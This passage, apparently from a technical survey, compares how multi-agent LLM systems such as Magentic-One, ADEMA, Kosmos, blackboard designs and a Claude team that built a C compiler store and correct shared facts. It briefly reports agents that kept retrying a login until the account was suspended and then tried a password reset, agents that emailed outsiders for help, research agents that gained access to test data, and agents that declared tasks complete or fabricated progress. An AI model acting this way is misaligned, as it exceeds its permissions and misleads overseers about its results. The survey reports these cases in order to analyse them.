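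*ToolSelf* (2026) comes closer to such a test, but with a different system and a small model, Qwen3-8B. Its agent reconfigures itself between stages of a task. The full version scored 35.2% on GAIA, or 58 of 165 questions. Without the knowledge carried over from earlier stages, it solved 45, and without explicit sub-goals, it solved 51. Carried-over knowledge mattered most on questions of medium difficulty, where removing it cut the score from 36.0% to 22.1%. On the easiest questions, the agent did slightly better without it. This supports writing findings down for longer tasks, though it doesn't show that a list has to separate facts from guesses.

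*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports that preventing an orchestrator from revising the tasks it had delegated lowered success by 10.2 percentage points on GAIA2, a benchmark in which requirements can change during a task. But adding more machinery for recovery does not always help. *ChromaFlow* (2026) reports that an expanded set-up for orchestration and recovery solved 27 of GAIA's 53 easiest validation questions, while the simpler version solved 29. That difference could be chance, but the expanded version also logged 141 error traces, compared with 62 for the simpler one.

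### Why runs still failed

Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each run and sort the causes into categories. The most common cause was persisting with actions that didn't work, such as repeating a failed search without changing the query. The second was inadequate checking, such as when the orchestrator declared a task complete without verifying the necessary criteria. The third was inefficient navigation of websites. These labels are a rough guide because they all came from GPT-4o, which was also the main model used in the runs.

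The progress ledger should catch the two leading problems, since the orchestrator uses it in every round to check whether the team is repeating itself and whether the request is satisfied. But the counter goes up only if the orchestrator recognises a loop or a lack of progress, so the safeguard fails when the orchestrator judges this wrongly. AutoGen's household experiment avoided this problem by counting repeated actions instead.

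Replanning can also lead agents to do things their developers don't want. During development, a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to a test website. They retried until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. In a few other cases, agents tried to get help from people, for example by emailing a textbook's authors. The agents failed because they lacked the necessary accounts and tools, or because a human observer stopped them.

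Ma and colleagues tested how many failures a better plan or instruction could repair. They added checkpoints to Magentic-One to save its state at every step, then split each failed run wherever the orchestrator had replanned. A model proposed what had gone wrong in each part and edited the plan or an instruction, and the agents continued from there. Each edit got three attempts. On the easiest GAIA questions, 27.5% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 17.6% on a harder GAIA set. Some might have succeeded without the edit, since a model doesn't act the same way each time. Still, having a model criticise and revise the final answer rescued none of the 26 failed runs in the harder set.

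Many edited instructions achieved nothing because WebSurfer could not carry them out. It had no way to jump to the bottom of a page, and it returned empty summaries of PDF files. After the researchers fixed both problems, editing the instructions could solve three questions that it had not solved before. Without these fixes, an orchestrator could recognise that the team was stuck and replan repeatedly without making progress.

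### Who may mark a fact as verified

The task ledger separates facts from guesses, but the same model writes both lists and moves items between them. According to *AgentX* (2025), all of Magentic-One's agents receive the facts and the plan, but after using a tool, an agent passes on its reflections on the output instead of its whole context. So if FileSurfer misreads a table, the orchestrator may record the mistake as verified without having seen the table.

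In some later systems, a program keeps the record of progress instead of the model. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses Magentic-One's two ledgers for tax decisions, but an ordinary program maintains them, assigns subtasks in a fixed order, validates each result and counts the retries. This works because the steps are known in advance, which they rarely are in open-ended web research. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), a task's state changes only when the surrounding program observes an event. A task counts as completed only if the log contains a successful attempt, whatever the agent reports.

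*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a ledger for mathematical research with four fields: an identifier, the task, its owner and its status. Software checks that every pending item has an owner. According to the paper, this prevents agents from using vague language to fabricate progress. A fixed field rules out vague wording, but an agent can still choose the wrong status unless something else checks the work.

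*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives evidence that an outside check helps. The full system passed all ten test problems, one only partially. It passed six when workers reviewed their own results, and a seventh was marked as solved until a later review overturned it. It passed eight with a flat notebook of facts, the part of the experiment most like Magentic-One's ledger. Ten problems are too few to measure either effect precisely.

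Even a separate verifier can leave an error in the record. In one run of *PANINI-DR* (2026), a research system, the verifier endorsed eight facts. A later check flagged a conflict between the year recorded for a film, 2016, and the release date in the cited source, 19 January 2017, but did not change the record. The check could find the mismatch only because the record pointed to a specific passage, and Magentic-One's ledger doesn't have to include such references.

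An accurate ledger can also leave out something that matters. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the example of several agents updating a program. Each agent finishes its subtask, so the orchestrator can correctly list every subtask as done. But some agents worked from an old version of a shared component, and one overwrote another's changes to a file, so the combined program fails its tests. The list of finished subtasks doesn't show these conflicts, which are in the repository.

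### Magentic-One in Microsoft's current framework

Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, includes the design as a pattern called Magentic, which Microsoft declared stable for both Python and .NET in July 2026. The standard manager uses the prompts from the 2024 paper, and developers supply their own team of agents. They can also set limits, and the sample code allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the pattern's performance outside the original Magentic-One design is "untested".

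A person can now review the plan before the team starts and again after a stall. The reviewer sees the current progress ledger and either approves the plan or asks for changes. *Magentic-UI* (2025), Microsoft's research system for people and agents working together, similarly keeps a progress ledger for each step of the plan and requires the user's approval for any new plan. During a review, someone outside the team might notice that a "verified" fact is wrong, but only if they check more than the plan.

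*AgentNLQ* (2026), which turns questions into database queries, calls Magentic-One's original use of the two ledgers unnecessary overhead for that task. It writes the fixed background into the task ledger once and then updates only the progress ledger. Running the query provides direct feedback, so the system has less need for a model to judge its progress.

### The four questions

| Question | Magentic-One |
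|---|---|
| Does the system store a claim apart from its message? | Yes. The task ledger holds facts and guesses, though as text and not as separate records. |
| Does the claim have a status? | Partly. It can be verified, a guess, or still to be looked up or derived. There is no heading for refuted claims. |
| Does the record link the claim to its evidence? | No. The orchestrator may mention a source, but the format doesn't require one. |
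| Do those who rely on the claim learn when it changes? | Partly. After replanning, agents work from the new ledger with their old contexts cleared. Until then, a correction is only in the conversation. |

In the slow website example, the orchestrator could record "a memory leak is not the cause" as a verified fact, and the code agent would still have that result after a reset. If the load test then turned out to have run against the wrong server, the orchestrator could correct the entry the next time it replanned. But the outer loop, which updates the task ledger, runs again only after a stall. A team that relies on a false fact but appears to be making good progress could therefore keep that fact in its ledger until the end of the run.

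## ADEMA and Kosmos: hypotheses and findings kept as stored records

Magentic-One's ledger separates facts from guesses, but it has no heading for ideas the team has disproved and doesn't require a source for any entry. ADEMA does record disproved ideas, because it gives every hypothesis a status, which can be "disproven". Kosmos, an automated research system from the company Edison Scientific, does provide sources, linking every statement in its reports to the code or publication it is based on.

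### One round of ADEMA

Zhou and Chan built ADEMA, published in April 2026, for long tasks that end in a document or a program. A run starts with a task, a set of roles and a budget, plus the saved state of an earlier run if there is one. The program then repeats this loop:

1. It calls the next specialised agent. The agents work one at a time, as in a relay.
2. It collects the agent's contribution and adds it to a log.
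3. Two evaluators, which are models from different families, score the contribution, and the program merges their scores using weights.
4. It updates the hypotheses, the milestones and the direction for the next round.
5. If something interrupts the run, it saves a checkpoint and exits.
6. If the history is getting too long, it condenses earlier rounds into a summary.

After the loop, the program assembles the finished files and checks them, for instance by compiling any code. If the polished version fails these checks, the program uses a rougher one.

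Each hypothesis in the table is marked as proposed, validating, proven or disproven. In the slow website example, "a memory leak slows the web server" would be marked proposed at first, validating during the load test, and disproven afterward. The table is separate from the summaries, so this result could remain on record even if a summary left it out.

Zhou and Chan don't give a rule for changing a status, such as what score or evidence moves a hypothesis from "validating" to "proven". Evaluators from different model families are less likely to miss the same error, but they could still both accept a load test that ran against the wrong server. The list also has no status for an inconclusive test. If the load test crashed after ten minutes, the hypothesis would have to stay at "validating", indistinguishable from one that an agent was still working on.

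ADEMA also gives each agent a reputation based on how often its contributions count as innovative. Agents with a better reputation get more tokens, and the program can replace those that keep scoring poorly. This could disadvantage an agent whose job is to rule ideas out, if the evaluators see little innovation in a negative result.

### Sixty runs and one failure

Zhou and Chan first present four showcase runs: a programming task, a literature review, a task with an interruption, and a structured report on a regulatory problem in Latin America. All four produced the required files. The interrupted task needed two attempts, and the second continued from the saved state.

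The main experiment ran the same four scenarios three times with each of five versions of the system, 60 runs in total:

| Version | Valid runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full ADEMA | 12 of 12 | 916 seconds |
| Single model | 12 of 12 | 292 seconds |
| Without checkpoints | 11 of 12 | 878 seconds |
| Without the second evaluator | 12 of 12 | 1,119 seconds |
| Without condensed summaries | 12 of 12 | 794 seconds |

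The only invalid run was in the interruption scenario and had no checkpoints. Zhou and Chan conclude that checkpoints are the one mechanism a run needs to finish after an interruption. That is plausible, but the other two interrupted runs without checkpoints did finish, so the conclusion is based on a single failure.

The single model finished every task in about a third of the time full ADEMA took, and produced as many files, reports and checkpoints per run. The additional agents and records therefore made no difference to whether a run finished on these tasks. They could have improved the content, but a run counted as valid if it delivered usable files, even if the claims in those files were wrong. Zhou and Chan acknowledge that their measures don't establish factual accuracy.

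Since 59 of the 60 runs were valid, there were also almost no failures that better records could have prevented. ADEMA's premise is that long tasks often fail because knowledge drifts, and testing it would have required tasks on which the simpler versions often failed.

Two smaller tests also found little difference. Across four runs, the final quality score was 8.40 with replacement of weak agents and 8.36 without it. In the other test, an uninterrupted run scored 8.64, and one that stopped and resumed scored 8.45.

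### The hypothesis table was never tested separately

None of these experiments removed the hypothesis table. Zhou and Chan cite the showcase runs as the main evidence for ADEMA's hypothesis and milestone mechanisms. Those runs show that a program can maintain such a table while it works, but they don't show that the table improves the work.

The differences were larger on a separate benchmark of programming tasks. Full ADEMA scored 8.00 and 7.93, while versions without the condensed summaries, some of which also lacked the evaluator, scored between 6.92 and 7.63. This suggests that the summaries and evaluation helped. But the scores were for qualities such as innovation and logic, and a Gemini baseline labelled "iter10", apparently ten rounds of work by one model, tied for first place. On analysis tasks, the same baseline scored 8.30, above ADEMA's 7.60 and 7.30.

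Zhou and Chan ran AutoGen but not CAMEL or MetaGPT. AutoGen averaged 131 seconds per run, produced no executable files or documentation, and failed to resume after any of three crashes. Zhou and Chan call the comparison a "paradigm-difference reference" and say it isn't a fair contest. Their set-up treated AutoGen as a conversation without saved state, although a developer can give its agents tools for writing files and can save a team's state, as in the poem example.

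The designs of earlier frameworks therefore support Zhou and Chan's criticism of them, but ADEMA's results do not. A direct test would keep ADEMA's agents, evaluators and checkpoints, remove only the hypothesis table, and count how often agents reopened questions they had already settled. The meeting-scheduling experiment in MASBench, which gave agents a record of rejected slots, came closer to this test than anything in the ADEMA paper.

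### Kosmos: two kinds of agent and a world model

Kosmos divides its agents by task rather than by job title, running many copies of one agent that analyses data and another that searches the literature. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how the agents work together through a "structured world model", a shared store of what the run has found so far.

A scientist supplies a research question and a dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten analysis and search tasks, adds summaries of the results to the world model, and queries it to choose the next tasks. When Kosmos determines that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. A run lasts up to 12 hours and includes about 200 agent runs, which together execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers on average. That is far too much text for one context window. Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos*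 calls the world model the system's core innovation because it keeps the research focused on its objective over tens of millions of tokens.

In one run, Kosmos investigated why certain neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where an early sign of Alzheimer's disease appears, are especially vulnerable to ageing. It found that the gene Atp10a becomes less active in these neurons with age. The gene encodes a flippase, a protein that helps keep a particular fat molecule on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that they did not, and that nine of them had declined as well.

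This negative result led to the run's main discovery. When the molecule reaches the outside of a cell, it acts as an "eat-me" signal to the brain's immune cells. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose the ability to hide the signal, and the researchers found a weaker form of the same pattern in an independent dataset. If the system had recorded only that it had "looked into other flippases", as in the summary of the website investigation, a later agent would have lacked this finding.

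Kosmos can also rule something out too firmly. In a study of cooled mouse brains, it concluded that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and ruled out that they were making more from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data showed only how much of each substance was present, not how fast cells were producing it, so the conclusion could not be definitive. If a shared record contained only "ruled out", agents working on later tasks would not see that limitation.

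### Traceable statements can still be wrong

Each statement in a Kosmos report cites either a publication or a notebook containing the analysis code. To measure accuracy, the researchers asked experts to check 102 statements from three reports using their own analyses or literature searches, without seeing the sources Kosmos used.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Number that fits the percentage |
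|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements interpret or combine results, and Kosmos often treated a statistically significant result as a scientifically important one. The sample of 19 is small, so the true accuracy could be well above or below 57.9%. The gap still matters for any system that stores conclusions, because a reader can check an analysis by rerunning its code. The sources for a synthesis support only its parts, so checking them may not reveal a mistake in how Kosmos combined them.

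A typical discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims. At the overall accuracy rate, about five of them would be wrong, and readers can't tell from the citations which five. Mitchener and colleagues say there is no reliable automatic way to tell whether a claim is accurate, new and important, so experts have to spend considerable time checking.

An outside check produced mixed results. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, examined three hypotheses from Kosmos about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared each with what randomly chosen genes would have predicted:

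- Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts a cell's response to radiation. About 76% of random five-gene sets had an equally strong or stronger correlation, so Nusrat and Nusrat classed the hypothesis as false.
- It proposed two genes that predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than a typical random gene, but the other, CDO1, beat 99.6% of them. They classed the CDO1 result as well supported.
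- It proposed a 12-gene signature that predicts whether prostate cancer will return. The signature ranked patients by risk better than most random sets but did not separate high-risk from low-risk patients unusually well. They classed it as uncertain.

The classification "false" is too strong because the first test had data from only four cell lines, too few to rule out a real relationship. "Not supported" would be more accurate, but none of ADEMA's four states has that meaning.

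### What is known about the world model

The Kosmos paper explains what the world model does but gives few details of its contents. Mitchener and colleagues don't list its fields, show a sample entry or explain what happens when two summaries disagree. They also report no run without the world model.

The paper's evidence that Kosmos stays coherent comes from research groups who judged its findings. They estimated that a 20-cycle run did work that would have taken them about six months, roughly twice as much as after five cycles. Kosmos evidently kept producing useful findings late in a run, but the extra cycles also let it do more analyses and read more papers, and the estimates can't separate that effect from the world model's.

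Edison has since redesigned the system. In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call the 2025 version "Legacy Kosmos" and say it would answer a simple question about allergy tablets by building a complex model of how the body processes the drug. In the new version, one persistent agent writes code, talks with the scientist and starts subagents that share its files. White and colleagues define the world model as the agent's predictions of how experiments will turn out, whereas the 2025 paper described a store of summaries of finished tasks. A system could use both, but they still don't disclose how the world model is organised.

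OpenScientist, an open-source alternative, keeps intermediate findings in a "Knowledge State Data Structure" and refines them over several rounds, according to Scripps AI Enablement.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) later compared several systems by having each build a program that classifies variable stars. The program from Kosmos scored 85.1% and the one from their own system scored 86.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An ordinary coding agent that kept working towards a fixed goal scored 84.1%, so a simple loop came close to both research systems on a task with one clear measure of success. This is little evidence about open-ended research, where an agent has no score to show which of its ideas have failed.

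### The four questions for ADEMA and Kosmos

| Question | ADEMA | Kosmos, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system store a claim apart from its message? | Yes. Hypotheses have their own table. | Yes. The world model stores summaries of task results, though their format is undisclosed. |
| Does the claim have a status? | Yes. It is proposed, validating, proven or disproven. | Not disclosed. |
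| Does the record link the claim to its evidence? | Partly. The program keeps logs and scores for each round, but the paper describes no link from a hypothesis to them. | Yes in the reports, where each statement cites code or a publication. |
| Do those who rely on the claim learn when it changes? | Partly. The program updates the next agent's direction, but the paper describes no recheck of dependent hypotheses. | Partly. New tasks draw on the updated world model, but the paper describes no recheck of earlier findings. |

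Neither system documents what happens to work based on a claim that turns out to be false.

### A wrong entry reaches the whole team

A false claim can do more harm in a shared table than in a conversation. Agents reading the conversation also see who made the claim and how others replied, but the table may list it as "proven", without any doubts they raised, and mislead every agent that uses the table.

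Errors compound when new findings rest on old ones. Suppose a task relies on three stored findings, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, the rate for Kosmos's data analyses. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

0.855³ ≈ 0.625

or about 63%. Kosmos's statements come from finished reports, so its stored summaries may be more or less accurate than this.

Companies are already selling or testing shared memories for agents. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a test version that Tencent released in August 2026. It stores chat history, tested procedures, documents and an index of a team's code. Each item has an owner, a version, a status and a setting for who may read it, and new items are private by default. For example, a research agent might receive market reports and a programming agent the code index.

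According to Kerner, the documentation describes no way to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already read and used, or to settle a contradiction between two agents' memories. Developers raised the same concerns within hours of the launch. One pointed out that an outdated entry can reach people who never saw the session that produced it. Kerner reports no case of this happening in Team Memory.

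Transcripts can also contain errors, which agents may summarise and spread in much the same way, so the objection doesn't show that transcripts are better. It does mean that a status is useful only if something keeps it accurate.

### Facts that go out of date

A fact that an agent has stored can also become false without anyone saying so. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice this. In one example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest it for next week's commute.

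STALE has 400 such conflicts, which the researchers placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They asked three questions about each. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for instance by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan for the daily commute. The third mentions neither fact and asks, say, for a commuting plan. The table gives the share of correct answers:

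| What the question tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising that the old fact no longer holds | 80.5% | 19.8% | 90.0% |
| Rejecting a request that assumes it does | 22.0% | 0.0% | 76.5% |
| Acting on the change without a reminder | 63.0% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 8.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ordinary models. When asked, it usually identified a fact as out of date, but it still went along with most requests that assumed the old fact was true. All the models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

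Conflicts were harder when the new message affected an old fact only indirectly. For example, a broken leg makes cycling impractical, whereas a new apartment in Portland replaces an old address in Seattle. On the direct question, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69% when the effect was indirect and 92% when the new message concerned the same fact.

Adding a memory system often failed to help. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tried. When it stored new evidence, it found the outdated entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update, so both versions stayed in memory. When a request was based on the old fact, LightMem's answers were wrong 99% of the time, even if it had retrieved the new evidence.

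Their own prototype, CUPMem, checks old entries when new evidence arrives. It searches for facts on the same subject and for others that the change might affect, and a model decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one. Entries are active or stale, and CUPMem marks the current value as unknown if the old one is no longer safe to use and has no replacement. When answering questions, it treats stale entries only as history. If a question assumes that an outdated fact still holds, CUPMem rejects the assumption and answers from the active entries.

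These steps raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, which is good evidence that managing the status of stored facts helps. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels, the wider search or the rules for using the results. CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at acting on a change without a reminder, so marking an entry as stale doesn't ensure that an agent will act correctly on the change.

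STALE tests single assistants on everyday facts, so its results may not carry over to research teams. But agents in a team often receive instructions that contain assumptions. If an orchestrator asks the database agent to add an index "now that we have ruled out a memory leak", the database agent faces much the same problem as an assistant asked for a bicycle maintenance plan. It has to question the premise even though the request gives it no reason to.

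### Tracing and replacing shared entries

A team's store also has to record who wrote each entry and make corrections available to others. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested this with MemClaw, a commercial memory service. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes MemClaw, and the study didn't compare it with another system. The researchers did publish their test records and report several faults.

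MemClaw can store where an entry came from. The researchers tested this with 50 chains, each leading from an observation to a hypothesis, then a remedy and a check. Every chain could later be traced back to its start, with the right author identified at each step. Such links could help someone find what depended on an observation that turned out to be wrong. However, the test program supplied the links, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves them, but not whether agents would record the right ones.

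Replacing old entries worked less well. In 200 trials, two writers gave different values for the same fact, such as the region where a service runs. MemClaw accepted both entries in 90 trials and marked the older one as outdated each time, but it recorded a replacement in only 98 of the 200 trials overall.

The cause was a filter that rejects duplicates before MemClaw checks for contradictions. "The load test ran on the production server" and "The load test ran on the staging server" are almost identical, so the filter could discard the correction as a repeat. It rejected 206 of the 400 entries, though some were real duplicates that the test had produced by accident. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first when an entry has a structured subject, property and value.

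A newer entry may also be less accurate than the one it replaces. The test counted any replacement of an earlier value by a later one as a success, and could not show which was true. If an agent misread a log and replaced a true entry with a false one, the same mechanism would spread the error. The old entry and its links would remain in the store, so an agent or a person could still find and restore it.

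In a test of eight facts, another agent found each one on its first search after MemClaw had saved it. But an agent that had already read the old entry would miss a correction unless it searched again.

### Rechecking what the record says

Even when a claim's source is stored, someone has to check the claim against it. DiscoveryAgent assigns this to "audit agents", which take no part in the original research. Queen and colleagues argue that systems like Kosmos often bury their reasoning in long notebooks and unstructured logs. Their DiscoveryAgent saves a checkpoint of every action, with the code and data at that point, so an audit agent can trace a claim to its analysis and rerun that analysis.

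To test this, the researchers inserted false claims into the records of DiscoveryAgent's research. An audit agent found them with few misses or false alarms (an F1 score of 96.5%). In a separate study, people's reported findings were nine times as likely to match an inserted error when they had an audit agent as when they had only the paper and code. Real errors may be harder to find than inserted ones, which contradict the analysis in the record. If the analysis itself rests on a wrong assumption, the claim will still match it.

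The audit agents also found that, during one project, the research agents had gained access to the test data while still developing their model. Such access makes a model's results look better than they are. The researchers identified the round when this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, closed off the test data and repeated the affected work.

This handles dependent claims more thoroughly than changing one status from "proven" to "disproven", because it also removes later results that relied on the mistake. It also takes more work, since the team has to redo everything from that point, including work that may have been sound. If the agents had correctly recorded which claims depended on which, the team could redo only the affected parts.

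## Blackboards and code repositories as shared workspaces

ADEMA's table of hypotheses has a predecessor in Hearsay-II, a 1970s program for understanding spoken questions. Hearsay-II stored its guesses as separate records with ratings, and independent specialist modules built on them. This arrangement became known as a blackboard system. Large coding projects now work in a similar way, with many agents reading and changing one repository and seeing there what the others have done.

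### Hearsay-II

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II to answer spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Speech is ambiguous at every level. A sound may be a "b" or a "p", similar sounds can form different words, and the words may fit together in several ways. So the researchers divided the necessary knowledge among specialist programs. One proposed syllables, another proposed words, and others combined words into phrases.

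Each specialist responded to certain kinds of entry on the blackboard and never sent messages to the others. The blackboard had several levels, from stretches of sound up to phrases and the final database query. Each hypothesis included the part of the utterance it covered, how credible it was, and which other hypotheses supported it.

Suppose someone asks for "papers on chess". A word specialist posts two candidates for the last word, "chest", rated 60, and "chess", rated 55. A grammar specialist predicts which topics can follow "papers on", and its list includes "chess" but not "chest". It posts the phrase "papers on chess" with a link to the word "chess". "Chest" stays on the blackboard, so the program can return to it if the phrase doesn't fit the rest of the question.

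Several specialists often had something to contribute at once, so Hearsay-II's scheduler estimated how useful each possible action would be, ran the most promising one, and then chose again because the blackboard had changed. The scheduler could read from the records which ideas were still open. AutoGen's group chat manager also chooses who acts next, but it has to infer from the conversation which ideas are still open.

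Hearsay-II understood about 90% of its test sentences with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system, understood about 95%. It combined its vocabulary and grammar into one large network in advance and searched for the most likely path through it. Hearsay-II's explicit hypotheses made its reasoning easy to inspect and extend, but they did not make it more accurate than Harpy. Hearsay-II's designers also knew in advance what kinds of hypotheses it would need, whereas a team investigating a slow website does not.

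### A blackboard for language models

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, applied the idea to language models. Their system, LbMAS, first creates experts to suit the question. Five standing agents join them:

- a planner
- a critic, which points out errors
- a conflict-resolver, which looks for contradictions
- a cleaner, which deletes useless or repeated messages
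- a decider, which gives the answer once the blackboard holds enough to support one

In each round, a control unit, which is also a language model, reads the blackboard and chooses which agents will act. The agents have no memory of their own. Those chosen read the whole public part of the blackboard, whereas agents in MetaGPT subscribe to selected messages. If two agents contradict each other, they can argue in a private space and then post their revised views on the public part. The system gives its answer after at most four rounds.

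Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of questions, using a mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Average of six tests | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Competition maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone, step by step | 74.6 | 35.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen alone, step by step | 80.1 | 44.9 | 76.4 |
| ChatEval, a team that debates | 80.6 | 51.3 | 70.2 |
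| LbMAS | 81.7 | 54.0 | 72.8 |

The paper reports that LbMAS leads single models by 4.33 points, but this is its average lead over Llama and Qwen. Its lead over Qwen alone is 1.6 points. Llama, the weaker model, seems to have lowered the mixed team's maths score, because LbMAS scored 78.6% on MATH when all its agents used Qwen. When they all used Llama, it scored 58.4%, which is lower than a single Llama model scored. LbMAS also calls its models many times for each question, so some of its gain may come from extra computation.

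Its blackboard is closer to a chat than to Hearsay-II's blackboard, because it holds messages without ratings or links to supporting evidence. The cleaner could also remove a refuted idea along with the reason it failed, and another agent might then propose the idea again. *ARIADNE* (2026), which presents a system for competitive programming, describes a blackboard more like those of the 1970s, which gradually accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results.

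### When two agents save the same file

Agents in a chat can only add messages, but in a shared file they can also replace text. This creates a new way to lose information. Suppose the team investigating the slow website keeps its suspected causes in one file:

| Step | What happens | Memory leak | Missing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both agents read version 7 | Being tested | Being tested |
| 2 | The code agent saves version 8 | Refuted | Being tested |
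| 3 | The database agent edits its copy of version 7 and saves it as version 9 | Being tested | Established |

The code agent's finding has disappeared, although neither agent made a mistake and the program reports no error. This is called a lost update. It happens because each save replaces whatever was in the file, a rule known as "last write wins".

Khan (2026) reports in *S-Bus* a test in which four agents wrote to one shared key, a named entry in a data store. Under this rule, silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials. However, the section Khan cites for this figure describes a different experiment, in which four agents worked on a bug in Django, a web framework, and each wrote to its own entry. None of their 60 attempts to save conflicted.

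The figure is still plausible because it follows from the rule. If four agents read the same version and each saves a replacement, only the last one survives. In another of Khan's experiments, this rule preserved 10 of 40 contributions in every trial.

Khan also cites Cemri and colleagues for the claim that consistency errors cause 23% to 31% of failures in LangGraph. Their study of agent failures does not support this. LangGraph was not among the seven systems they examined, and none of their 14 kinds of failure is called a consistency error.

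The proposed remedy, S-Bus, is a program that sits between the agents and their shared data. It gives each entry a version number and logs which versions each agent has read. An agent can save a new version of entry k only if both of these conditions hold:

- The current version of k is the one the agent expected to replace.
- For every other entry j in the agent's log, the current version of j is the one the agent read.

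If either condition fails, S-Bus rejects the change, and the agent has to read the new versions and try again. In the website example, the database agent's save would fail at step 3. The agent would then read version 8 and add its finding without erasing the code agent's. Programmers call this optimistic concurrency control, because agents work without locking anything and S-Bus checks for conflicts only when they save.

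The second condition also catches errors other than overwrites. In Khan's example, an agent writes a script for the database PostgreSQL because a shared description says the project uses it. Meanwhile, another agent changes the description to SQLite. The script doesn't overwrite anyone's work, but it is now for the wrong database. S-Bus rejects it until the agent has read the new description.

Khan tested this with four agents that designed a data pipeline, each responsible for one part. Without the check, 590 of 639 saved changes relied on an outdated version of another agent's part, compared with none of 638 with the check. The test did not measure whether the designs improved. In a separate experiment with 600 runs, in which each agent again had its own entry, a model judged every result coherent, with or without the check.

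When all four agents wrote to the same entry, the check made contradictions slightly more common. The model judged the final text contradictory in 90 of 90 runs with the check and in 77 of 90 without it. One agent might set the share of equities in a portfolio at 65% and the next at 60%, and S-Bus kept both contributions. Preventing lost updates doesn't settle disagreements, nor does it help if an agent fetches the latest version but continues to reason from an old copy in its context window.

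Khan reports two further results that count against adopting S-Bus in particular. PostgreSQL and Redis, two widely used data stores, prevented overwrites as well as S-Bus did. On programming tasks in which each agent had its own entry, AutoGen's teams succeeded 88% to 90% of the time, compared with 70% to 74% for teams using S-Bus. Khan suggests that AutoGen benefited from an orchestrator that put the subtasks in order.

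### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Git already has a version check of this kind. Each programmer works on a separate copy, and Git rejects an upload that would discard changes others have made. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated almost entirely through Git to write a compiler, which translates C programs into instructions for a processor.

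The agents had no orchestrator and no way to message each other. To claim a task, an agent added a text file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and the second agent had to pick another task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. The program then started a new session with an empty context.

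Agents started each new session with no memory of earlier work, so Carlini instructed them to keep progress files up to date. An agent stuck on a bug often also kept a list of failed approaches, though the system did not require one.

Some agents had special roles. One merged duplicate code, another worked on the speed of the compiler, which was written in Rust, and a third criticised the design as an experienced Rust programmer would. Carlini did not compare this team with one of 16 agents without roles.

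Claiming tasks worked well while there were hundreds of independent failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task with no separate parts to claim. All of them hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. Different agents could then find and fix bugs in different files without more communication.

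Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from uploading changes that broke existing code, but breakages were still common when Carlini tried to remove the compiler's last limitations.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The compiler still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its output ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

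### Cursor's browser: from locks to planners

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, ran a larger experiment in which agents built a web browser. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes hundreds of agents working at once, while Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, mentions thousands.

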